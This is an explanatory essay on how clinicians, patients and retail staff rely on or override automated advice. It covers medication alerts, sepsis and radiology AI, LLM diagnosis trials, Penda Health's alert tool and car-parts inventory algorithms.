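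A technician would once have counted out the tablets by hand, and Wachter thinks they would have stopped about halfway to ask what was going on. By 2013 the hospital had a $7 million robot, which packed the whole dose.

The nurse who received it was working on an unfamiliar ward. She found the dose strange and thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed the order and prompted her for 38 more. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she then wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

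The doctor and the pharmacist under-relied on the software by dismissing correct warnings, and the nurse over-relied on the barcode scan. The scan worked as its designers intended. As Wachter explains, it checks whether the tablet in the nurse's hand matches the order. It does not check whether the order makes sense. The nurse's trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity, because she trusted the medication system as a whole rather than only the match that the scan checks.

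She also had more faith in the order because a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it. Both had dismissed a warning to do so, and their disregard for the warnings helped lead her to trust the order too much. Seeing the two dismissed warnings on her screen would have given her a good reason to stop.

Telling staff to trust the computer more might have helped the doctor and the pharmacist, but it would have made the nurse even less likely to question the dose. Wachter doubts that vigilance can solve the problem. In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor* (2026), he argued that people are badly suited to monitoring a technology that has been right the last hundred times.

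### How often clinicians override

Reviews usually quote override rates of 49% to 96%, a range that comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* still gives this range, with a median of 87% for interaction alerts. Newer reviews show little sign of improvement. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a 2024 review for the US government, found that override rates were high and varied between studies. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, who reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts in 2026, still describe poor user acceptance as a limit on what these systems can do.

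The kind of alert makes a large difference. Nanji and colleagues, whose study HealthExec summarized in *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*, counted all kinds of alerts for American outpatients. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted only interaction alerts graded "very severe" at a large teaching hospital. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs.

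| Alerts | Number of alerts | Share that clinicians overrode |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, American outpatients | 157,483 | 53% |
| Very severe interactions, teaching hospital, 2019–2021 | 38,409 | 88% |
| Interactions, Medina hospital, 2020 | 7,098 | 92% |
| Painkillers and genetic results, 2020–2024 | 2,361 | 37% |

The genetic alerts probably did better partly because they contained information that doctors could not have guessed. Doctors accepted only 40% of these alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but 96% (912 of 949, from the same counts) when the patient had not. If a patient has already taken the drug without trouble, the doctor has some evidence against the warning, though only weak evidence if the harm builds up slowly.

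Doctors can override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason for overriding was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). In about 60% of overrides, then, doctors kept the prescription but said they would do what the alert recommended. Some may have just clicked the first acceptable reason, so the true share is unknown.

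### Which overrides were mistakes

Reviewers have to look at the patient's record to find out whether an override was right. Nanji and colleagues judged 53% of overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts.

Doctors overrode these two kinds of alert almost equally often, at 78% and 77%. But they inappropriately overrode about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts, compared with about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts. A hospital that tracked only its override rates would miss this roughly elevenfold difference.

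The difference may come from whether the doctor or the software has better information. Allergy lists often include old or mild reactions, such as an upset stomach, which the doctor can ask the patient about. Warnings about kidney function use a blood test result that the doctor may not have looked at.

Reviewers of interaction alerts have mostly agreed with doctors' decisions not to act on them. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant in practice or concerned risks that the doctors were already managing. But the doctors had done nothing in the cases that did justify action, and the researchers did not know why.

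At the teaching hospital, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides of very severe alerts and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. If those overrides were typical, doctors were right to keep the prescription about 97% of the time. But they overrode nearly 34,000 alerts in three years, so 3.2% would be almost 1,100 overrides, or about one a day. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations. They may have trusted a colleague more than a pop-up, but the pharmacists had also filtered out nearly all the cases that needed no change.

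### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* occurs when busy workers become desensitized to warnings and ignore them or respond badly. Doctors with alert fatigue no longer read warnings closely enough to tell whether they matter, so their overrides differ from reasoned ones, but the override rate includes both.

PSNet blames both the number of alerts and their low value. As with the alarms described earlier, most alerts can be false even when the detector is good. Bedside monitors add to the number of alerts. In one study, those on 66 intensive-care beds produced more than 2 million in a month. PSNet also cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to monitor alarms.

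Whether clinicians override an alert seems to depend more on how many alerts the patient has than on how busy the clinicians are. In a 2017 study that PSNet summarizes, primary care clinicians were more likely to override when a patient had several alerts, but overall workload made no difference. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become automatic after enough false alerts. The same may well happen when a doctor sees several trivial alerts about one patient.

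Hospitals can easily miss the harm caused by excessive alerts when they classify errors. If a doctor ignores an important alert after seeing 57 others that day, the hospital may record this as a human mistake in an incident report. Wachter told PSNet he would count it as harm caused by the technology, much as Parasuraman and Riley traced some human error to design.

The software may still be worth having. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* reports moderate evidence linking computerized prescribing that includes medication checks to fewer medication errors, and weaker evidence linking it to less harm from drugs. Pop-up warnings can account for only part of these improvements, because the systems also standardize doses and eliminate bad handwriting.

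### Sorting, blocking and removing alerts

One remedy is *tiering*, which means making serious warnings look different from minor ones. In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions, only one of which sorted its alerts by severity. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

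The hospital with tiers reached 100% because it blocked those orders outright. Moderately severe alerts are a better test, since doctors at both hospitals could override them. They accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. That gap is large, but other differences between the hospitals may have contributed to it, and doctors still rejected most of the alerts even with tiers.

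A more recent hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, found an even larger gap between strong and weak alerts. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). These figures suggest that reminders are close to useless as a safeguard, but they don't show what would happen if the hospital moved an alert from one level to another, because the levels covered different kinds of error.

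Blocking an order changes what doctors do, but it also stops them when they are right. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-block in a randomized trial, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert was meant to prevent doctors from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic in Septra. Doctors who met the near-block gave up the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the near-block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

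Blocks therefore suit orders that almost no patient could need. A limit at several times the maximum dose would have stopped the order for 38½ tablets and rarely interfered with legitimate ones. Blocks suit drug interactions less well, because a doctor may reasonably decide that a patient needs both drugs despite the risk.

Removing bad alerts avoids this problem, and a few rules can account for much of the volume. At the teaching hospital, one combination of two types of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the very severe alerts. The researchers attributed false alerts partly to an overly broad screening interval, which can flag a patient who stops one drug before starting the other. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a misdirected alert that prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. An old diagnosis such as depression could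 trigger it, whatever the patient was in hospital for, and the alert gave the nurse no way to act on it.

Beyond such clear cases, doctors disagree about which alerts a hospital can safely drop. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes an attempt to use machine learning to decide. The program was 91–96% accurate at predicting which alerts doctors would override, but at the teaching hospital, predicting an override every time would have been 88% accurate. Predicting overrides is also the wrong goal, because a filter trained on doctors' past behaviour learns to hide the warnings they wrongly ignored. The overdose warning that the UCSF doctor dismissed would have counted as an example of an alert to suppress.

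Developers also have a legal reason to keep weak alerts. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary that found them reluctant to remove any because they feared liability if a patient was harmed without a warning. Nobody seems to face a similar risk for adding an unnecessary alert.

PSNet recommends learning from aviation, where designers keep minor alerts out of the cockpit. In *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter, who had visited Boeing, told UCSF that pilots there spend thousands of hours testing a new cockpit while engineers watch. Hospital software could use more testing of this kind. But having fewer alerts probably won't be enough, because pilots follow only a little over half of collision-avoidance orders even though these are rare.

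### A sepsis alert and lower mortality

It is harder to establish whether following an alert saves lives than whether people follow it. The best-known attempt to measure the effect on survival concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which delaying antibiotics can be fatal. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to look for signs of sepsis in patients' records and prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

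*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other flagged patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and how the illness presented.

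This comparison was observational. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm promptly, and their reasons may have been related to the patient's chances of survival. Suppose that confirming an alert has no effect. Of 1,000 hypothetical patients, half have clear signs of sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and the other half have vague signs and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the vague ones.

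| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear signs** | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| **Vague signs** | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| **All** | 600 patients, 80 deaths (13.3%) | 400 patients, 70 deaths (17.5%) |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed, even though confirmation did not help them. Statistical adjustment can remove this kind of distortion only if the records include its cause. They may not include how a patient looked at the bedside or how short-staffed the ward was that night. A short-staffed ward would be slower to confirm alerts and to provide other care.

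Prompt confirmation could plausibly help by leading to earlier antibiotics. Henry and colleagues found that when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter. But a doctor who already suspected sepsis would have confirmed the alert quickly, and would have ordered antibiotics quickly even without TREWS.

A trial could answer part of the question by showing the alerts on some randomly chosen wards and hiding them on others. That would measure the benefit of having TREWS, given how often clinicians respond. To isolate the effect of responding, researchers would have to randomize something that changes how clinicians respond, such as a phone call about unanswered alerts.

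## Doctors, patients and correct answers from AI

A medication alert usually warns a doctor only that an order may be wrong. Newer AI systems can propose the diagnosis or treatment, and they are often right. Yet in several experiments, people who could consult such a system gave far fewer correct answers than the system did alone. Some left out symptoms it needed, some received the right answer but didn't choose it, and some adjusted their own answer towards it but not far enough.

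### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known of these experiments tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

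Physicians' median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 three times without a physician, and its median score was 92%.

Three transcripts were lost, but the other 22 show that every physician consulted the chatbot. The physicians may have gotten worse answers from it than the researchers, who had refined their prompt over several rounds. The physicians had no training in prompting, and only 8 of the 50 used a language model every week. Goh and colleagues suggested teaching doctors to write better prompts or building good prompts into hospital software.

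Alternatively, physicians may have stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations, and that the confidence interval rules out a large benefit from ChatGPT but not a modest one.

The scoring may also account for part of the gap. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 points, the same as a complete list of findings supporting one candidate diagnosis. A language model can easily fill in every box on the form, while a physician with an hour for six cases has reason to be brief. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high for physicians with ChatGPT as for those without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so we can't tell from this trial whether ChatGPT helped them name the disease.

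GPT-4 also had an advantage it would lack in a clinic. Clinicians had already examined each patient and written up the relevant facts, so the model never had to find out what was missing.

### Answers lost in conversation

People who consult a chatbot about their own symptoms have to decide which facts are relevant. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use any other source.

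| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone, on average** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People using the models** | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question.

Participants sometimes reached wrong answers because they gave the model incomplete information. They had the full scenario in front of them, but in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers sampled, their first message included only part of it. One participant given a gallstones scenario described severe stomach pain that seemed to follow a takeaway meal, but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

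Even so, GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations. Roughly half of the loss therefore happened before the model named a relevant condition (from about 95% to 66%), and the other half afterwards (from 66% to under 35%).

Much of the second half may only look like under-reliance. The models typically offered about two conditions per conversation, and only about a third of those were relevant. Participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. Someone without the medical training to tell a right suggestion from a wrong one can't simply follow advice that includes both. Calculating an adherence rate requires assuming that the machine made a single recommendation.

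The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Developers often test medical chatbots with a second language model playing the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer relying on such a test would have greatly overestimated how well real people do with the chatbot.

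The participants were not ill, and a person in pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. All three models are also well behind those available in late 2026. A better model could prompt users for the missing facts and give a single answer, which would address both parts of the loss, but only a test with real users can show whether it does.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

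*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler arrangement with 227 professional radiologists. The AI system examines the X-ray itself and displays a probability beside it, so missing facts and muddled lists can't explain poor use of the system.

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw either the image alone or the image with the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

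The AI, a program called CheXpert that uses only the image, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own judgments would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history cut their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

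The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account. When they could see a prediction, the average gap between their probability and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. Only 16% of them thought the AI was inaccurate. They seem to have combined its predictions badly with their own judgment, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated how.

Their method works with odds, the probability that something is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A perfect reasoner starts from their own odds and multiplies them by the strength of the new evidence. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and each term can have a weight:

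log(final odds) = b × log(strength of AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1. In the model that fitted the radiologists best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The AI then provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 8. A perfect reasoner arrives at odds of 2, or 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at

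0.25^0.88 × 8^0.26 ≈ 0.51

which is a probability of only 34%. The researchers call this underweighting *automation neglect*.

The AI made the radiologists worse in many cases, especially when its own prediction was uncertain. Underweighting the AI's prediction would waste much of its value, but it would not cause this, because the radiologists would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm by a second error, *signal dependence neglect*, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as a separate opinion although it comes from the same X-ray they have just read.

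A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence can even revise their own estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 5% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, 30% is worrying, because it is six times the usual rate. But suppose the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that would normally lead the AI to predict 70%. Then 30% is reassuring, because something else in the image has lowered the prediction. The radiologist should lower their estimate, but one who treats the prediction as independent will raise it.

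The recorded judgments fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their probabilities after seeing it, while a perfect reasoner would on average have lowered them. The researchers also grouped the judgments by how treating the AI as independent should affect them. Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct answer, which is counted as either 0 or 1.

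| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of judgments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Right direction, not too far** | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| **Right direction, possibly too far** | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| **Wrong direction** | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about +0.002. The AI helped a lot in a quarter of the judgments and did a little harm in the rest, so radiologists could respond to a good AI without improving on average.

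Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first error but not the second. It would raise b, so a radiologist moving in the wrong direction would move further. To benefit reliably, radiologists would need to learn what the AI adds to what they can already see, which is harder than learning how accurate it is.

Agarwal and colleagues studied a different remedy, dividing cases between the AI and radiologists. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. The best policy therefore gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For one type of abnormality, cloudy areas in the lung, radiologists took part in 51% of cases even when a missed diagnosis was very harmful, and in most of those they worked without the AI.

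This policy leaves about half the cases to the AI alone, based on an experiment that measured accuracy as agreement with five specialists. It also assumes that radiologists would behave the same way if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases. Individual results varied considerably around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. The researchers doubt that the result necessarily applies to generative AI, which can explain an answer as well as give a probability.

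### Acting on a red alert

Another way to avoid these errors of combination is to let clinicians work as usual and interrupt them only when the AI finds a problem. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built such a tool on GPT-4o. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how Penda's clinicians largely disregarded the tool at first and how the company responded. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

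Most of the care at Penda comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship year. An early version of the tool gave feedback when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and often did not act on feedback that was correct. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs by itself each time the clinician leaves an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It then shows one of three results:

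- **Green:** a tick, meaning that it found no concern.
- **Yellow:** a bell, which the clinician can open or leave.
- **Red:** a pop-up about a serious problem, which the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.

Clinicians can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. If they make a change, the tool checks the record again and usually turns yellow or green if the problem is gone.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others it ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. The company tracked the share of visits *left in red*, meaning the last check in at least one category was still red. At first this share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little, although Penda's reviewers found them generally sound.

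Penda sent staff to watch clinicians at work and found that some of the causes were practical. So many requests had slowed the system that feedback did not arrive in time. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Even a prompt alert could come too late if the clinician had just explained the plan to the patient and would have to take it back.

Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit and wait for the check before taking the next step. A respected colleague at each clinic promoted the tool. Clinicians also saw their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

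To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing about the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it.

| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **History-taking** | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| **Choice of tests** | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| **Diagnosis** | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
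| **Treatment** | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The reduction in treatment errors later tripled, although the tool still used the same language model. This is good evidence that the way a clinic introduces an AI system can matter as much as the system itself. Penda was also speeding up the software and adjusting the alerts during the first month, so the results don't show how much the coaching contributed.

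Some of the improvement came before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and barely changed among the others. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned what it would flag. But the least responsive clinicians' left-in-red rate got worse again towards the end of the study.

A visit left in red was not always a mistake. The raters found a treatment error in 68.1% of the visits where the treatment was left in red, so the clinician's decision may have been defensible in the other third. They also found one in 33.6% of the visits where the treatment ended in green. A clinician who took the green tick as approval would have been over-relying on it. (Both figures are rough, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.)

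A harder problem is that the raters judged the written record, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better. This probably explains part of the large effect on history-taking, but is less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions.

Patients' own reports do not depend on the notes, but they were inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the call. Patients' opinions may be a poor test anyway. Those who had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had not, perhaps because they had wanted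 medicine.

Acting on the alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The tool prevented about one treatment error every 14 visits. That is very roughly 48 extra minutes per error prevented, although the tool also prevented other kinds of errors in that time.

One death shows how hard it can be to tell whether a clinician ignored an alert. Early in the first month, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The child died. At the time, the software did not reliably display red alerts or record whether anyone had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician dismissed the warnings or never saw them.

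### A classifier that got worse

Penda's coaching made sense because most of the red alerts were justified. But clinicians who have learned to act on an AI system's advice also need to notice if the system stops working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) used heart sounds to test whether people notice such failures.

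The 48 participants, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. For each one, they also received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system with 96% accuracy. The researchers had actually set the recommendations by hand, so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In that final set, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

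As the system got worse, the participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did not follow it completely, since following every recommendation in the last block would have scored zero. But they would have done better without it. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the recommendation, which provided a measure of unaided accuracy. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, and from the second block on it was higher than accuracy with the system's help.

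The participants also relied too little on the system when it was good. In the first block, they scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time, so they would have gained by following it more. In the same session, they relied on it too much when it was bad. Their trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale as the system got worse.

In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who had to answer before seeing the recommendation scored 52%, while those who saw it from the start scored 65%. Anyone in that block who changed their answer to match the system gave up a correct one. Designers call requiring a first answer *cognitive forcing*, and the rationale is that a person who has already formed a view should find it easier to reject bad advice.

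Only 6 of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. The participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Those in the group that answered first became less confident in their first answers, though the accuracy of those answers held steady.

Given what they had been told, this was a reasonable mistake. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes that the system is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

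(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Deferring to the system is the better choice in each case, as long as the 96% figure holds. A rise in how often the doctor and the system disagree would be evidence that it no longer does. At 96% accuracy, this doctor should disagree with the system on about 2 recordings in 10. If the system were always wrong, they would disagree on 8 in 10. A person judging one recording at a time may not keep that count, but software easily could, provided that the doctor records an answer before seeing the advice. Requiring a first answer might therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the individual decision.

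Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a failing system, because they can monitor results across many patients.

The experiment's conditions were harsher than those of most real failures. Systems rarely decline from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, and besides the recording, the participants knew only the patient's age group and sex. But a slower or less regular decline might be harder to notice, and a doctor on a ward has less time to listen to a recording again.

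### Trials with newer models

Doctors now seem to get more out of language models than they did in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but that doesn't mean they do as well as the models themselves. Even GPT-4 had helped physicians when the task was choosing treatments rather than making diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 physicians that ended in April 2024, those with GPT-4 scored over 6 percentage points higher than those without it. More recently, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit for students.

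In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first without help and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. This 11.8-point gain is much larger than the 2-point gain in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but the tests differed, and some of the improvement may have come from looking at the questions a second time.

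The gap between doctors and models narrows only if doctors improve faster than models. If a doctor gains 12 points from a model that has gained 20, the doctor is further behind. Models have improved a great deal, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported on a system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. None of these results shows that the gap has closed.

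When physicians in the 2026 experiment had been wrong and the model was right, they still adopted its answer only 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well.

Their responses depended heavily on whether the model's answer came with a citation that supported it.

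| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician wrong, model right:** adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| **Physician right, model wrong:** kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians accepted both correct and wrong advice more often when it came with a citation. With a citation, they adopted 77% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. A citation was some reason to trust an answer, because about 70% of correct answers had one, compared with about 50% of wrong answers (estimated from the overall rates). But physicians seem to have trusted citations far more than that difference justifies.

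If citations really cause this change, they lead to 43 more correct answers in every 100 cases where the doctor was wrong and the model was right, and 57 more wrong answers in every 100 where the doctor was right and the model was wrong. Adding them therefore does more good than harm only if cases of the first kind outnumber the second by at least four to three. A strong model would probably meet that condition on most questions, but could still fall short on the rare or unusual cases where a doctor's own judgment is most valuable.

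## Warehouse packers and shop managers who overrule the algorithm

Retailers can often measure in money whether staff were right to overrule the software, while researchers who study doctors usually have to ask other doctors whether ignoring a computer was right. Retailers can also apply staff overrides in some stores, ignore them in others and compare the profits, which hospitals can rarely do. Experiments of this kind have found that some overrides lost money and others made it, sometimes at the same company.

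### Merchants who kept slow-selling parts

An American chain of car-parts shops built a tool to help decide which parts each store should carry. A single car model has about 30,000 parts, few of which fit other models, and a driver whose car has broken down won't wait for an order. The tool uses local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part at each store, and it flags weak sellers for removal. The merchants who decide what the stores carry could keep a flagged part, and they overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022).

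The chain's sales records could not show whether the merchants were right. If a merchant keeps an alternator and it earns $30 in a year, that was a good decision if its replacement would have earned $20 and a bad one if the replacement would have earned $50. The store stocks only one of the two, so nobody sees both figures. Comparing overridden recommendations with accepted ones doesn't solve this, because the parts that merchants fight to keep probably differ from those they let go. (Court records have a similar gap, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.)

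A chain with hundreds of stores can test the merchants' overrides and the algorithm's recommendations at the same time. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, two business professors, had one chain apply the overrides in some stores and ignore them in others chosen at random. This made the two groups of stores alike on average, so a difference in profit reflects the overrides. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

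George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that stores that honored the overrides made 5.77% less profit. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% on new products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

The merchants' advantage with new products came from private information. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore learn which new parts are selling before the chain has any sales data of its own. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers talk about this all the time. For a part that has been on the shelves for ten years, these conversations add much less to what the sales records already show.

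These results support letting merchants overrule the tool on new products and holding them to it on old ones.

### When private information is worth adding

In a later experiment at a car-parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that letting merchants adjust the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% compared with running the system without them. The merchants changed the forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, and the algorithm still worked out how much to stock. The results may have been better than in the earlier experiment because the merchants could contribute what they knew while the software did the calculation. But the two experiments also differed in their products and in the decisions the merchants made, so we can't tell from them whether adjusting an input is generally better than overriding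 a result.

Even a well-informed merchant can make a forecast worse, because every adjustment also adds some error of its own. If adjustments are neither too high nor too low on average, the change in the forecast's average squared error is

variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the algorithm's errors

The covariance is negative when merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. Their adjustments help only if it is negative enough to outweigh the first term. For example, if the algorithm is always wrong by 10 units, in either direction, and a merchant always adjusts by 10, adjusting in the right direction removes the error, but adjusting in the wrong direction doubles it, which raises the squared error from 100 to 400. A merchant who picks the right direction 70% of the time leaves an average squared error of 0.3 × 400 =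 120, up from 100. Merchants in this example have to be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error.

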